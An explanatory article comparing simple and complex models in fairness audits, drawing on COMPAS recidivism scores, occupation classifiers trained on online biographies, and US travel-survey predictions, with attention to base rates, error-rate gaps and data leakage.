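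The last row of the table supports Northpointe's defence that flagged defendants of both races were about equally likely to reoffend, and Chouldechova found the scores roughly calibrated by race. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied with likelihood ratios, which divide the true positive rate by the false positive rate. The ratio was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that, among defendants with higher scores, white defendants were more likely to reoffend than black defendants. But in its own counts, 59% of the white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of the black defendants. White defendants had a lower overall rate of reoffending, so their ratio would have to be 2.62 for the share of flagged defendants who reoffended to be 63% in both groups. The unequal ratios are another form of the conflict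 between calibration and equal error rates, so they add no separate evidence of bias.

### Two inputs in place of 137

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College trained the reference models for a 2018 article in *Science Advances*. One was a logistic regression on seven inputs from the Broward records: age, sex, the current charge, its severity, adult convictions, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours. Another used only age and number of previous convictions. They also tried a nonlinear support vector machine, which can separate recidivists from other defendants with a curved boundary, while logistic regression is limited to a flat one.

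For a human comparison, the researchers recruited 400 people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 defendants from a sample of 1,000. Twenty people rated each defendant, and the researchers took the majority vote. In a second version of the experiment, the raters also learned the defendant's race.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| COMPAS, all 7,214 defendants | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression, seven inputs | 66.6% |
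| COMPAS, sample of 1,000 | 65.2% |
| Majority vote of raters, race hidden | 67.0% |
| Majority vote of raters, race shown | 66.5% |

According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, the two-input regression was almost identical to COMPAS in accuracy and bias. In Route Fifty's *Study* (2018), a news report on the work, Dressel said that neither more data nor a more complex classifier had improved accuracy.

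The human votes also had a racial gap in error rates. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues reanalysed the 1,000 defendants in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018). Across COMPAS and both versions of the human vote, false positive rates were 39–45% for black defendants and 25–32% for white defendants, while false negative rates were 26–30% for black defendants and 40–50% for white defendants. With a sample this small, each false-positive gap is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so the differences between COMPAS and the raters mean little. The gap was present even when raters weren't told the defendant's race, and telling them moved their scores by only about 0.15 on a ten-point scale.

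A formula with two weights and a constant can produce much the same racial gap as COMPAS. The gap doesn't require a secret formula or a long questionnaire, so an auditor would be wrong to blame it on the complexity of COMPAS. A complex model could still add to a gap that a simple one already has.

COMPAS may also be less complex than its questionnaire suggests. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues pointed out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that relatively few of the changeable personal circumstances it records, such as employment or drug use, contribute to the risk score. COMPAS was also at a disadvantage in the accuracy comparison, because Dressel and Farid fitted their regressions to Broward outcomes, while Northpointe had to issue its scores before those outcomes existed. COMPAS is therefore better described as the tool already in use than as a rival model trained on the same data.

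Two predictors can have similar gaps in error rates between groups and still flag different people. Tan and colleagues found that COMPAS and the human vote disagreed on 32% of defendants, so replacing one with the other would change the predictions for those defendants but leave the group error rates roughly the same.

### Why the gaps are similar

Differences in base rates could produce most of the gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants in any of these predictors. Suppose COMPAS had the same 28% false negative rate for both groups, and a flagged defendant in either group had a 63% chance of a new arrest. By Chouldechova's identity, the false positive rate for white defendants would then be 27.5%, still 17 points below the rate for black defendants. Any other model with those two values, including a deep network, would have the same gap for these defendants. Liu and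 colleagues trained logistic regressions on Dressel and Farid's version of the records and found them fairly close to calibrated, so the base-rate argument applies to the reference models too.

But these base rates count arrests, not offences. Holsinger and colleagues quote Dressel and Farid's caution that black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing. The regressions are trained on those arrests, and the audit scores every predictor against them, including COMPAS and the human raters, so agreement among the predictors can't reveal errors in the arrest records.

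The available inputs also predict reoffending poorly. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right for 55% of the 7,214 defendants. COMPAS was right about 10 percentage points more often, and the seven-input regression about 12. Tan and colleagues found that COMPAS and the human vote were both wrong for 19% of defendants, who were similar in age and number of prior offences to people the predictors got right. With inputs this weak, a model has to rely on broad differences in age and criminal record, and more black defendants with no new arrest end up above the cutoff.

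Whatever the base rates are, a developer's choice of inputs can widen the racial gap in false positive rates. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, studied Broward defendants from 2013 to 2016 and found that neighbourhood data substantially widened this gap but barely improved prediction. An auditor could detect such an effect by adding inputs to the reference model a few at a time.

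Two inputs may not be enough outside the Broward data. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the Broward experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got similar results, with accuracy of 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own logistic regression. In records from two other states, adding inputs such as employment, education and substance use improved the regression's ability to rank people by risk.

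The human benchmark was even less stable. Dressel and Farid had told raters after each answer whether they were right. When Lin and colleagues asked about violent reoffending in Broward, where the base rate was 11%, people who got no such feedback were right 60% of the time, compared with 89% for both COMPAS and the regression. (Predicting that nobody would commit a violent offence would also have scored 89%.)

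### Problems with the Broward records

Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argued in *It's COMPASlicated* that researchers should stop using the COMPAS data as a general test of fairness methods. Arrest is a poor measure of offending, and its errors differ by race. The criminal histories used as inputs have the same problem, since three past arrests are weaker evidence about a person where police arrest black men for trivial things. The race categories treat Hispanic as a race. Courts also detain some defendants before trial, and nobody can observe whether a detained person would have reoffended if released.

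ProPublica also made an error in building the dataset. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that the journalists required two years of follow-up for people who had not reoffended but did not apply the same cutoff date to people who had. This left too many recidivists in the data and raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. False positive and false negative rates barely changed, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. The share of flagged people who reoffend depends on the mix of outcomes. With the error rates held fixed, it would fall from 61% to about 52% at the corrected recidivism rate.

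This error changes the trained models' predictions but not the COMPAS scores, which were already set. A logistic regression fitted to data with too many recidivists overestimates risk and will flag too many people at a fixed cutoff of 0.5. Anyone repeating the comparison should correct the records before training the reference model.

Bao and colleagues criticized papers that use the data to promote a new method, not studies of a particular risk tool. Dressel and Farid's work is closer to the second kind, because they studied COMPAS itself in a county that used it. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), a methods paper, accepted the criticism but kept its COMPAS results as a purely technical comparison with earlier work.

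A reference model can still be informative when some recorded outcomes are wrong. Suppose a model flags 20% of people who don't reoffend and 50% of those who do, in both of two groups. Police miss some offences, so among people with no new arrest, 5% in the first group and 20% in the second have in fact reoffended. If the chance of arrest doesn't depend on the score, the measured false positive rates will be 21.5% and 26%. The difference in undetected reoffending causes this 4.5-point gap. A reference model with the same true error rates would show the same gap, and the auditor would be right not to blame the first model for it.

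The comparison becomes unreliable if one model depends more heavily on inputs that track policing, such as the number of past arrests. That model would then flag people whom police are more likely to catch, and errors in the records would no longer affect both models equally. The comparison also cannot recover the true gap. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) warns that a model's true fairness may differ significantly from what researchers measure on biased data.

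### The missing deep network

Dressel and Farid didn't train a deep network, so their results don't show whether one would have a wider or narrower gap on these records. The theory gives little reason to expect a large change in calibration, since greater complexity didn't improve accuracy and the linear model was probably not badly misspecified. But an auditor would still need to measure each group's error rates, because two equally accurate models can make different kinds of error, with one flagging too many people and the other too few.

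A sound test requires training each model many times. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models trained on the COMPAS data had radically different error rates for each group. Averaging the predictions of many models gave state-of-the-art accuracy and a false-positive gap of 1.8 to 3 points. The base-rate arithmetic allows a gap this small if the groups differ enough in their false negative rates or in the share of flagged people who reoffend. The result is still evidence against treating COMPAS's 21-point gap as an unavoidable result of predicting accurately from these records. Dressel and Farid showed that a simple model can have a similar gap, but they did not show that every accurate model must have one.

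## Occupations predicted from biographies: two linear classifiers and a recurrent network

Dressel and Farid's models used a few columns of a table. Researchers working with text must first choose how to turn words into numbers, and that choice can change the gap between groups even if the classifier stays the same. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) used the same online biographies to train two logistic regressions with different inputs and a deep network.

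The researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They found 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They deleted the first sentence of each, which gives the occupation, and trained each classifier to predict the occupation from the rest. They used pronouns to identify each subject as a man or a woman. Errors in this task could matter in recruitment, because a search tool that doesn't recognise a woman as a surgeon won't show her to a hospital looking for a surgeon.

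The word-presence model receives a 1 for every vocabulary word that appears in the biography and a 0 for every word that doesn't. It consists of 28 logistic regressions, each separating one occupation from the others, and it predicts the occupation with the highest probability.

The averaged-embedding model uses the same kind of logistic regression on a much shorter input. A word embedding is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar contexts have similar lists. De-Arteaga and colleagues took ready-made fastText embeddings and averaged them over the words in each biography.

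The recurrent network starts from the same embeddings but processes the words in order, both forwards and backwards. For the word at position $t$ it computes a list $h_t$ that also depends on the surrounding words. It then combines these lists with learned weights, a step known as attention:

$$x = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{u_t}}{\sum_s e^{u_s}}$$

Here $u_t$ is a score for how useful the word is. A final layer turns $x$ into 28 probabilities.

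The researchers trained each classifier once on the full text and once on "scrubbed" text, without first names or words such as "she", "his" and "mr". Scrubbing barely changed overall accuracy. Later reconstructions give a rough idea of how accurate the classifiers were. In *Null It Out* (2020), logistic regression was right 78.2% of the time using word counts and 78.1% using summed embeddings. In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019), Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi rebuilt the recurrent network with different embeddings and reached 81.8%, or 80.4% after scrubbing. Always answering "professor" would be right about 30% of the time. The network was therefore 3 or 4 points more accurate than logistic regression, although the two teams split the data differently.

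### How a gap compounds an imbalance

De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the gap in true positive rates for each occupation by subtracting the men's rate from the women's. They wanted to know how such a gap affects an occupation that already has a gender imbalance.

Suppose women make up a share $\pi$ of an occupation's $N$ members, and the true positive rates are $t_f$ for women and $t_m$ for men. The classifier correctly identifies $N\pi t_f$ women and $N(1-\pi)t_m$ men. Women's share of the people it identifies is therefore

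$$\pi' = \frac{\pi\, t_f}{\pi\, t_f + (1-\pi)\, t_m}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{t_f}{t_m}$$

If women are a minority in an occupation and $t_f$ is lower than $t_m$, they are an even smaller minority among the people the model correctly identifies. In the test data, 14.6% of surgeons were women. With gender words available, the word-presence model identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would identify 606 of the 854 men and 80 of the 146 women, so women would make up 11.6% of the surgeons it identified.

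The size of this effect depends on the ratio of the two rates, not their difference. A more accurate classifier that recognised 90% of male surgeons and 73.5% of female ones would have the same 16.5-point gap, but women would make up 12.3% of the surgeons it identified. Two models with equal gaps can therefore compound an imbalance by different amounts, which is another reason to report each group's rate.

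The effect also compounds if the people one classifier identifies become the candidates for the next. At the word-presence model's rates, women's share of surgeons would fall to 4.4% after five rounds. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds for the recurrent network and let the gap widen as the minority shrank. Both calculations cover only people who belong to the occupation. A recruiter would also see people wrongly labelled as surgeons, and including them could raise or lower the share of women.

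### Similar patterns, different sensitivity to pronouns

The correlations below are between an occupation's gap and its percentage of women, so a high value means a classifier tends to do better on the gender that is more common in the occupation.

| | Word presence | Averaged embeddings | Recurrent network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation, full text | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Correlation, scrubbed text | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
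| Predictions changed by swapping gender words | 5.5% | 12.2% | 4.6% |

The three correlations on full text are close, and base rates give a reason to expect that. Surgeons account for 5.4% of the men's biographies and 1.1% of the women's. (These figures come from counts published by Prost and colleagues, whose table has its "female" and "male" headings reversed.) If two biographies differ only in their pronouns, and the pronouns reveal only gender, an accurate classifier should give the woman about one-fifth of the man's odds of being a surgeon. More female surgeons then score too low to be classified as surgeons. Male nurses are at the same disadvantage. Any of the three classifiers can learn this from pronouns, so a deep network isn't needed to produce the pattern.

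The correlations are not a sound basis for ranking the models. With only 28 occupations, a correlation of 0.85 has a rough 95% interval of 0.70 to 0.93. The interval for the difference between two models would be narrower, because they share occupations, but differences of 0.01 to 0.04 are still small. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps. If one model's gaps were all twice another's, both would have the same correlation.

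The swap test shows a larger difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies, swapped the other gender words for their opposites and ran the trained classifiers again. The word-presence model then changed its label for some women from professor or physician to surgeon, and for some men from attorney to paralegal.

The two logistic regressions differ by 6.7 percentage points on this test, while the word-presence model and the network differ by only 0.9. Sensitivity to gender words evidently depends on the input representation too, and not mainly on whether a model is linear or deep.

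The algebra suggests why. If a biography contains $n$ different words with embeddings $e_v$, the averaged-embedding model's weighted sum for an occupation is

$$w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_v e_v \;=\; \sum_v \frac{w \cdot e_v}{n}$$

This is a word-presence model in which the weight on each word $v$ has to be $w \cdot e_v / n$, so the weights can't be set separately. If the embedding for "she" resembles those of words that are common in nurses' biographies, the model can't count those words in favour of nursing without counting "she" as well, whereas the ordinary word-presence model can give "she" any weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their numbers.

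Depth may still matter, because the network uses the same embeddings as the averaged-embedding model, yet swapping gender words changed 62% fewer of its predictions. Its extra layers may let it treat "she" differently from the words that resemble it. An auditor who chose the averaged-embedding model as the reference would conclude that the network was much less sensitive to gender words than a linear model, although it is about as sensitive as the word-presence model, which is also linear.

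The percentages are a limited measure of sensitivity because they include changes caused by deleting the first name and count switches from one wrong occupation to another. A classifier that often gives two occupations nearly equal scores will also change its prediction after almost any edit. Replacing a few neutral words would show how much of the 12.2% was due to gender.

### What remains after scrubbing

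Scrubbing reduced the gaps, but the correlations stayed above 0.7. To test whether the scrubbed text still revealed gender, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers on 42,000 biographies, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. A logistic regression on word presence predicted gender correctly 65.5% of the time and a recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

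The network therefore extracted slightly more information about gender, perhaps because it can use word order and context. But a model can detect gender without using it in a way that produces a gap, and the correlation was 0.74 for both the scrubbed occupation network and the word-presence model.

The words that best predicted gender were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation network gave the word "women" more attention when it was trained on scrubbed text, which suggests that it used such words in place of the missing pronouns. Deleting these words as well wouldn't remove all the differences, because men and women in the same occupation may also specialize in different areas or describe themselves differently.

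### Changing the input while keeping the model

In the original study, the network differed from the word-presence model in both its input and its layers. *Null It Out* separates these two differences by using logistic regression throughout and changing only the input. One input was the output of BERT, a deep language model trained beforehand to predict missing words in a large body of text. The researchers left BERT's weights unchanged.

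They summarised the gaps with a measure from Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, the root mean square over occupations:

$$\mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{y} \mathrm{gap}_y^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more influence and prevents gaps in opposite directions from cancelling.

| Input to logistic regression | Accuracy | RMS gap | Correlation with share of women |
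| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word counts | 78.2% | 20.3 points | 0.894 |
| Summed fastText embeddings | 78.1% | 18.4 points | 0.896 |
| BERT output | 80.9% | 18.4 points | 0.883 |

BERT's output raised accuracy by almost 3 points, but its gap was the same as that of the fastText embeddings. Both gaps were 2 points smaller than the gap for word counts, though this difference is uncertain. When *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) repeated the experiment, the gaps for word counts and fastText embeddings were both about 17 or 18 points.

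Prost and colleagues kept the recurrent network's design but changed its embeddings, starting from a widely used set called GloVe. They also trained a logistic regression to predict gender from the network's last layer, to check how much information about gender reached it.

| Input to recurrent network | Accuracy | Mean gap | Gender predicted from last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe embeddings | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
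| GloVe, gender words scrubbed | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Gender removed from neutral words | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Gender removed from all words | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

The third row shows a standard method for reducing bias in embeddings, which increased the gap. The method finds the direction in which pairs such as "he" and "she" differ, then removes that component from neutral words but keeps it in words that are meant to indicate gender. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small, irregular gender components had partly hidden the signal from the pronouns, so removing them made the pronouns easier for the classifier to use. Removing the direction from every word and making pairs like "he" and "she" identical reduced the gap to 6.9 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

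Changing the embeddings while keeping the network's design fixed therefore changed the mean gap by 5 points. Prost and colleagues gave one figure for each version and did not estimate how much it would vary with retraining. Their 9.1 points and the 18.4 points from *Null It Out* also do not show that the network halves the gap, because the two figures are calculated differently. Prost and colleagues averaged the absolute gaps, while *Null It Out* reports a root mean square, which is always at least as large as that average for the same gaps.

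These experiments separate representation from model class, but the distinction isn't sharp. *Null It Out* points out that a deep classifier can be split into an encoder, which turns the text into a list of numbers, and a linear last layer. In this sense, a network is a linear classifier that learns its own representation. Training an MLP on the averaged embeddings and comparing it with the logistic regression on the same input would test the effect of depth more directly.

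Another experiment in *Null It Out* shows that model class can matter even when the representation is fixed. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate the embeddings of words associated with men and women. The researchers then repeatedly removed the directions that linear classifiers relied on, until linear accuracy fell to 49.3%. An MLP with one hidden layer still reached 85%. An auditor who used a linear reference model to check whether an input still contained gender information could therefore miss information that a network could use.

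### Pretrained language models

Most later work on these biographies uses language models already trained on large amounts of text. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) fine-tuned one such model, BERT, by training it further on scrubbed biographies labeled with their occupations. They measured the ratio $t_f/t_m$, the factor in the compounding formula. Women's share of an occupation in the biographies explained more of the variation in this ratio than BERT's tendency before fine-tuning to link the occupation with "he" or "she".

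This seems to support the base-rate explanation, but balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation left the ratios almost unchanged. If the classifier had learned the gap only from unequal numbers in the biographies, balancing those numbers should have reduced the gap. BERT may have learned the same associations from its original training text, since an occupation with few women in one collection of web pages probably has few in another. Removing 75 words with embeddings close to "he" or "she" did reduce the gaps.

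An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, ran a much larger version of the swap test. They gave four open language models written instructions but no training examples from the task. For each occupation, they chose 135 biographies of men and 135 of women and inserted each of 470 first names into every biography, which required about 3.6 million prompts per model. Because every name appeared in the same biographies, differences in how men and women describe themselves couldn't affect the comparison.

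The models were better at recognising an occupation when the name matched its usual gender. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the true positive rate and how often women have the name was −0.55 for pastors and 0.68 for dietitians. These correlations measure how consistently the rate changes with the name, but not by how many percentage points. In one example, the model classified a biography about sports-themed religious books as a pastor's when the name was Luis or Logan, and as a journalist's when it was Alejandra or Margarete.

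A swap test can't replace measuring the gap between real men and women. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) compared the two methods on fine-tuned BERT and a related model, ALBERT, and found that they can show bias toward opposite genders for the same occupation. For example, a classifier might be more likely to predict "surgeon" when a biography uses male pronouns and still recognise a larger share of the women who are surgeons, if their biographies describe surgery more plainly.

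More recent tests measured the gap in prompted models, but their figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama-3.1 had an accuracy of 72.4% and a root-mean-square (RMS) gap of 28.5 points before any mitigation, compared with 18 to 20 points for the logistic regressions in *Null It Out*. But the test used a lightweight version of the dataset, and chance differences increase the RMS gap when there are fewer people in each occupation. Four existing mitigation methods produced gaps between 25.9 and 30.4 points, so some widened the gap.

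Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, prompted 16 open language models with up to 9 billion parameters on 30,000 of the biographies. The best, Gemma2-9B, was right 74.6% of the time. *Null It Out* reports 78.2% for a logistic regression on word counts, trained on about 256,000 labelled examples. With this much training data, logistic regression can still compete with a small prompted language model.

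Kher and colleagues measured a different kind of gap. For each occupation, they compared the share of men and the share of women that a model assigned to it, then took half the sum of the absolute differences. Gemma2-9B had a gap of 23.5 points. A perfect classifier would have a gap of about 23 points on these biographies, because the men and women in the data have different occupations. The smallest gap, 13.3 points, belonged to one of the least accurate models, which was right only 28.7% of the time.

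## Travel surveys: logistic regression against a deep network

Zheng and colleagues used a logistic regression and a deep network to predict how people travel, and gave both models the same inputs, which the biography researchers did not do. Transport agencies use such predictions to plan bus routes and bike lanes. If a model misses many of the bus riders in one kind of neighbourhood, those neighbourhoods could end up with fewer buses.

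The logistic regression had no squared terms or products of inputs. The network had three hidden layers of 200 units. Both models received the protected attribute, such as race or income level, as an input. The researchers calculated the gap by subtracting the other group's error rate from the disadvantaged group's, so a positive gap means a higher error rate for disadvantaged people.

### Simulated travellers

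The researchers began with invented data, where they knew the true relation. Each simulated person belongs to one of two equally large groups and has an input $x$, such as income, that is higher on average in the privileged group. The remaining inputs $k_1, k_2, \dots$ are unrelated to group. The chance of a positive outcome, such as using a ride-hailing service, is $1/(1+e^{-V})$, with one of two formulas for $V$:

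$$V_{\text{linear}} = x + \sum_j \pm 0.5\,k_j, \qquad V_{\text{quadratic}} = -0.5 + x + 0.5x^2 + \sum_j \left(\pm 0.5\,k_j \pm 0.5\,k_j^2\right)$$

The computer picks each plus or minus sign at random. Group doesn't appear in either formula, so it affects the outcome only through its link with $x$.

With the linear formula, the two models had almost identical gaps in false negative rates. Both gaps grew as the covariance between group and $x$ rose from 0 to 0.4, although accuracy stayed the same. (A covariance of 0.2 means that the groups' average values of $x$ differ by 0.8 standard deviations.) Ride-hailing users in the disadvantaged group tend to have a lower $x$, so both models score more of them below the cutoff. Adding more unrelated inputs narrowed the gap, probably because $x$ then had less influence on the outcome.

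With the quadratic formula, the network had a smaller gap than the logistic regression at every covariance above zero, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that misspecification harms fairness as well as accuracy. They didn't explain how, but a possible reason, judging from the formulas, is that the logistic regression can't use the squared terms and so relies more heavily on $x$, the one useful input that differs between groups. With four other inputs, $x$ accounts for roughly half the variance of the logistic regression's weighted sum, whereas the linear term in $x$ accounts for only 22% of the variance in the true formula.

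A small example shows how this can produce a gap. Suppose an agency predicts ride-hailing from income and working hours, coded −1 for an early shift, 0 for normal hours and 1 for a late shift. In both groups, half of the people work normal hours and the rest split evenly between early and late shifts, when few buses run. High earners make up 70% of group A and 30% of group B. The shares who use ride-hailing are the same in both groups:

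| | Normal hours | Early or late shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High income | 40% | 90% |
| Low income | 10% | 60% |

Early and late workers behave alike, so the best linear weight on working hours is zero. The logistic regression gives every high earner a score of 0.65 and everyone else 0.35. At a cutoff of 0.5, it misses 19% of the ride-hailing users in group A and 56% of those in group B. A network can learn the true rates, which are above the cutoff for everyone on an early or late shift. It then misses 28% in group A and 22% in group B, and accuracy rises from 65% to 75%. Group B's miss rate goes from 37 points above group A's to 6 points below it.

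The result depends on which pattern the linear model misses. Here it misses shift work, which is equally common in both groups. In the admissions example, where a better fit widened the gap, the missed pattern was much more common in one group. Zheng and colleagues' simulation covers only the first situation, because all of its squared terms have the same distribution in both groups. It shows that misspecification can widen a gap, but not that it usually does.

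### The national survey

The researchers then used the 2017 US National Household Travel Survey (NHTS) to predict eight yes-or-no outcomes from 54 inputs describing each person, their household and the area where they live. For bike, bus, car and ride-hailing use, they compared false negative rates because they were concerned that a model might overlook people who depend on a service. For the other four outcomes, they compared false positive rates. One reason they gave was that a bank might refuse a loan to someone whom a model wrongly labels as financially stretched.

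The disadvantaged groups were non-white people, women, people with low incomes, people with a medical condition that makes travel difficult, and rural residents. The table covers three of the five comparisons. Each cell lists the logistic regression's result first and the network's second. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Accuracy | Race gap | Income gap | Rural–urban gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
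| Frequent bike use | 69.7% / 95.5% | 12.1 / −2.7 | −9.0 / −5.1 | 35.6 / 7.6 |
| Frequent bus use | 77.8% / 97.7% | −22.8 / −2.0 | −21.6 / −1.9 | 69.5 / 11.6 |
| Frequent car use | 84.0% / 98.0% | 14.0 / 5.8 | 35.3 / 13.3 | −6.8 / −2.6 |
| Ride-hailing use | 77.7% / 94.6% | 4.7 / 0.2 | 25.0 / 0.3 | 62.4 / 14.6 |
| Travel is a financial burden | 64.5% / 85.4% | 35.7 / 7.1 | 60.5 / 10.1 | 7.3 / 4.1 |
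| Petrol price affects travel | 65.2% / 85.6% | 30.3 / 5.6 | 56.4 / 8.4 | 24.4 / 8.2 |
| Works from home | 76.3% / 95.2% | −0.4 / −1.1 | 5.3 / −0.6 | 6.8 / 0.9 |
| Could work from home | 79.1% / 94.4% | −1.2 / −1.0 | −13.9 / −4.9 | −7.3 / −2.1 |

The network had the smaller gap in 38 of the 40 pairings of outcome and group, and the two exceptions involved gaps of 2 points or less. Between ride-hailing users with and without a medical condition, for example, the gap was 43.3 points for the logistic regression and 4.3 for the network. Gender gaps were mostly small in both models.

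The two models' gaps had the same sign in 37 pairings. Zheng and colleagues mention only one exception, race and bike use, but their detailed results show that the sign also changed for gender and for income in working from home. The network's gaps in those two cases were 0.6 points or less, so the changes mean little. The agreement in sign suggests that both models respond to the same differences between groups in the data. In the bus data, for example, 38% of the urban records came from frequent riders, compared with 11% of the rural ones. A model that predicts imperfectly will give most rural people low scores and miss many of those who do take the bus.

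The network predicted ride-hailing correctly 94.6% of the time, but the share of users it missed was still 14.6 percentage points higher in rural areas than in urban ones. In a version with two hidden layers, the gap was 22.2 points.

### The Chicago survey

Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on a 2018–19 travel survey from the Chicago region, using 13,730 records to predict whether people commute by car. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over five test sets.

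| | Logistic regression | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 91.7% |
| False-negative gap, race | 2.8 ± 0.9 | 8.7 ± 1.5 |
| False-negative gap, income | 14.5 ± 5.0 | 13.5 ± 11.6 |
| False-negative gap, disability | 8.5 ± 7.9 | 3.8 ± 3.6 |

Zheng and colleagues emphasize that all six gaps are positive, as they were for car use in the national survey. But the network's racial gap was three times that of logistic regression, even though the network made less than half as many errors overall. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that a better fit narrows gaps. The other two comparisons are too noisy to favour either model. Only about 2% of the people in the survey had a disability, so each test set included around 65 of them.

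### A penalty on the gap

The researchers also tried to narrow the gaps by changing what the models minimise in training. To the usual loss $L$ they added the correlation between a person's predicted probability $p$ and group $z$, calculated only among people with the same outcome $q$:

$$(1-\lambda)\,L + \lambda\,\big|\mathrm{Corr}(p, z \mid y = q)\big|$$

The penalty targets false negatives when $q$ is 1 and false positives when $q$ is 0. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on reducing the gap and less on accuracy. The table shows the penalty's effect on two of the survey's larger gaps. Each cell gives the gap in percentage points, followed by accuracy.

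| | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 0.8$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ride-hailing, rural–urban gap: logistic regression | 62.4, 77.7% | −6.4, 76.6% | −6.1, 75.9% |
| Ride-hailing, rural–urban gap: network | 14.6, 94.6% | 4.8, 90.6% | −0.9, 77.8% |
| Financial burden, race gap: logistic regression | 35.7, 64.5% | 0.0, 63.4% | −0.2, 62.7% |
| Financial burden, race gap: network | 7.1, 85.4% | 2.5, 74.6% | −1.4, 63.3% |

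At $\lambda = 0.2$ the logistic regression lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy on each task, while the network lost 4 on one and 11 on the other. The logistic regression probably improved with so little loss of accuracy because rural residence and race are among its inputs. Changing the weight on rural residence can raise every rural person's score at once. The network started with much smaller gaps, and closing them completely removed nearly all of its advantage in accuracy.

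The penalty also widened gaps that it didn't target. When the researchers penalised the network's rural–urban gap in ride-hailing at $\lambda = 0.8$, its income gap rose from 0.3 to 28.8 points and its medical-condition gap from 4.3 to 49.4. The ordinary logistic regression, which the heavily penalised network matched in accuracy, had similarly large gaps of 25.0 and 43.3 points.

In the Chicago data, a weight of 0.9 reduced the network's racial gap from 8.7 points to 0.1 and its accuracy from 91.7% to 82.7%. The network was still slightly more accurate than the ordinary logistic regression, whose racial gap was 2.8 points.

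### Households in both training and test data

Misspecification may not be the main reason for the network's advantage in the national survey. From the same inputs, the network predicted whether people call travel a financial burden with 85% accuracy, and the logistic regression with 64.5%. The network could have found complicated patterns in age, income and location, but it could also have memorised the answers of households that appeared in both its training and test data.

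Memorisation is a serious possibility, given the figures in the NHTS codebook. The codebook lists 129,696 households and 264,234 people, but Zheng and colleagues' data on financial burden has 703,647 rows, which means many people must appear more than once. Each row is probably one trip, since respondents reported more than 900,000 trips. For at least five of the eight outcomes, including bike use and financial burden, the survey recorded one answer for the whole household. Only 7,233 households reported cycling at least a few times a week, yet the bike data has 43,712 rows for frequent cyclists, or about six per household.

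Zheng and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, in which a model trains on four-fifths of the data and is tested on the rest, and they don't mention keeping each household's rows in the same part. If they assigned rows to the five parts at random, the chance that a test row from a six-row household has no counterpart in the training set would be $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. The training data would then include the right answer for nearly every household in the test set. With 54 inputs, the network has 91,601 weights and constants, enough to memorise a great deal about 130,000 households, while the logistic regression has 55.

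Hillel (2020), in *New perspectives on the performance of machine learning classifiers for mode choice*, measured this problem in other travel surveys. He reran an earlier comparison on 230,608 trips from a Dutch survey, first with trips split at random and then with all of a person's trips kept on the same side of the split. The models predicted whether each trip was made by walking, cycling, public transport or driving.

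| Model | Accuracy, trips split at random | Accuracy, people kept together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 57.8% | 57.7% |
| Neural network | 61.3% | 60.9% |
| Gradient boosting | 81.4% | 61.4% |
| Support vector machine | 79.9% | 45.2% |
| Random forest | 91.4% | 58.3% |

A random forest that had seemed 34 points better than logistic regression was less than 1 point better once the test data excluded people who also appeared in the training data. The neural network's results barely changed, which is evidence against assuming that every network memorises. Lecture slides from EPFL, the Swiss university where Hillel did this work, show the same pattern in London data. Random splitting inflated a network's results no more than logistic regression's, but it inflated those of tree-based models much more. Whether a network memorises depends on its size and how long it trains, and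 Zheng and colleagues trained theirs for up to 5,000 passes through the data.

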